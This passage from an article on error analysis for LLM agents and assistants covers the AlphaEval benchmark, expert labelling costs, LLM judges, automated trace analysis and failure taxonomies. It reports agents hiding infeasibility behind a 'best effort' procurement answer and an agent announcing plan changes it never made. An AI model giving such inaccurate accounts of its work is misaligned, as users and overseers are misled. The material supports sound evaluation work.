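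The override didn't reduce the number of mistaken rejections, but it lowered them to Severity 2 because users could still get an answer. A plain error count would have shown no benefit. The size of the benefit is unknown because the error rates in Adobe's published example are illustrative.

### An answer to an impossible request

Some failures become visible only when a team tests the work that customers pay for. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 94 tasks developed with seven companies, in fields such as procurement, investment and clinical research. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent software scored 64 out of 100. Stronger models have appeared since, so the kinds of failure are now more informative than the score.

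In one procurement task, the agent received a catalogue of 2,000 circuit boards and had to choose the cheapest combination that met a written list of requirements. When the requirements conflicted, most responses presented a "best effort" solution instead of saying that no solution existed. A buyer could then order boards that don't meet the requirements.

A program can catch this error by testing the proposed boards against each requirement. A similarity score might also catch it, but only if the test included an impossible request and the reference answer said that no solution exists.

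In other failures, one error caused more errors, or sections contradicted each other. In the clinical tasks, choosing the wrong first day made the dates of all later visits wrong. Some investment reports gave a market size of $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Each paragraph was plausible by itself, so a reviewer had to compare the sections to find the contradiction.

### The cost of expert time

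Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects. The first reading is a fairly small part of this work. At eight minutes each, 100 conversations take about 13 hours. Building LLM judges takes more work, because the guide recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode, and the team then has to compare each judge with human labels, as at Nubank. The guide therefore advises using code where a simple rule is enough and building judges only for persistent problems.

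The work also has to continue, because reviewers' standards change as they see more outputs. A support agent may pass every refund request to a person, as the policy requires, and a reviewer may realise how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations. Several of the companies behind *AlphaEval* raised their standards as agents improved. The researchers spent about a month with each company to work out what its tasks required.

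Adobe saved expert time by having trained non-experts do most of the labelling while engineers analysed a sample of the errors. Husain and Shankar advise against outsourcing error analysis because outsiders don't know the product and its users well enough. Non-experts may be good at spotting an unanswered question, but they are more likely to miss a Severity 0 error because the answer looks right.

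Language models can do part of the reading. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, tested AutoTraceGT, which reads records of agents' work, groups the problems and stops when new records add little. (Error analysis takes its steps from grounded theory, a social science method.) On three benchmarks, AutoTraceGT found 74%, 75% and 91% of the failure modes that experts had listed. It also found some that the experts had not listed, such as an agent that announces a change of plan and never carries it out.

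These results support having a model read alongside a person. They are weaker evidence for replacing the person, because the tool missed about a quarter of the experts' failure modes on two of the benchmarks, and another language model decided which categories matched. Husain and Shankar warn that a model may file complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, so a team never notices how many users find the product slow.

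### Failures that nobody has seen

A check built from observed failures can't cover a failure that hasn't appeared. If a team reads 100 random conversations and never sees a particular error, the error could still affect up to about 3% of conversations (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For an assistant with 10,000 conversations a day, that would be 300 of them. When more conversations stop revealing new failure modes, the team has probably found the common ones, but rare and serious ones may remain.

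Targeted samples of unusually long conversations, repeated attempts or complaints can help, although they favour problems that leave such traces. The 309 unattributed turns at Argonne are also worth checking, because a new kind of failure may fit none of the existing rules. If the program had been required to assign one of the five causes to every turn, it could have hidden such a failure in the wrong category.

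### Lists that do not transfer

A team that copies another product's list of failure modes may miss many of its own product's failures. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models build separate lists for agents in six domains. They compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared failure modes divided by the number of distinct failure modes across both lists. The average was 0.14, which is about the value for two lists of 20 that share five failure modes.

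The low overlap may partly reflect different names for similar errors. Some failures also depend on the task. For example, a programming agent may choose the wrong type of algorithm, and a science agent may produce a calculation that breaks a physical law, but neither error would be much use on a list of failures for a bank's support agent.

A general list of failure modes can still be a good start. In one test, a coding agent solved 60% of problems when it reviewed its work in free text, 68% with a fixed list of 14 failure modes, and 70% with a list built from its own records. The fixed list provided 8 of the 10 percentage points gained and required no new analysis.

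Argonne's five causes may apply to other assistants better than a list of specific errors would, since most assistants that search documents have the same main components. But all the labelled data came from one facility, so another team would have to test the rules on its own conversations. It would also need its own checks for errors such as giving Polaris instructions to an Aurora user.
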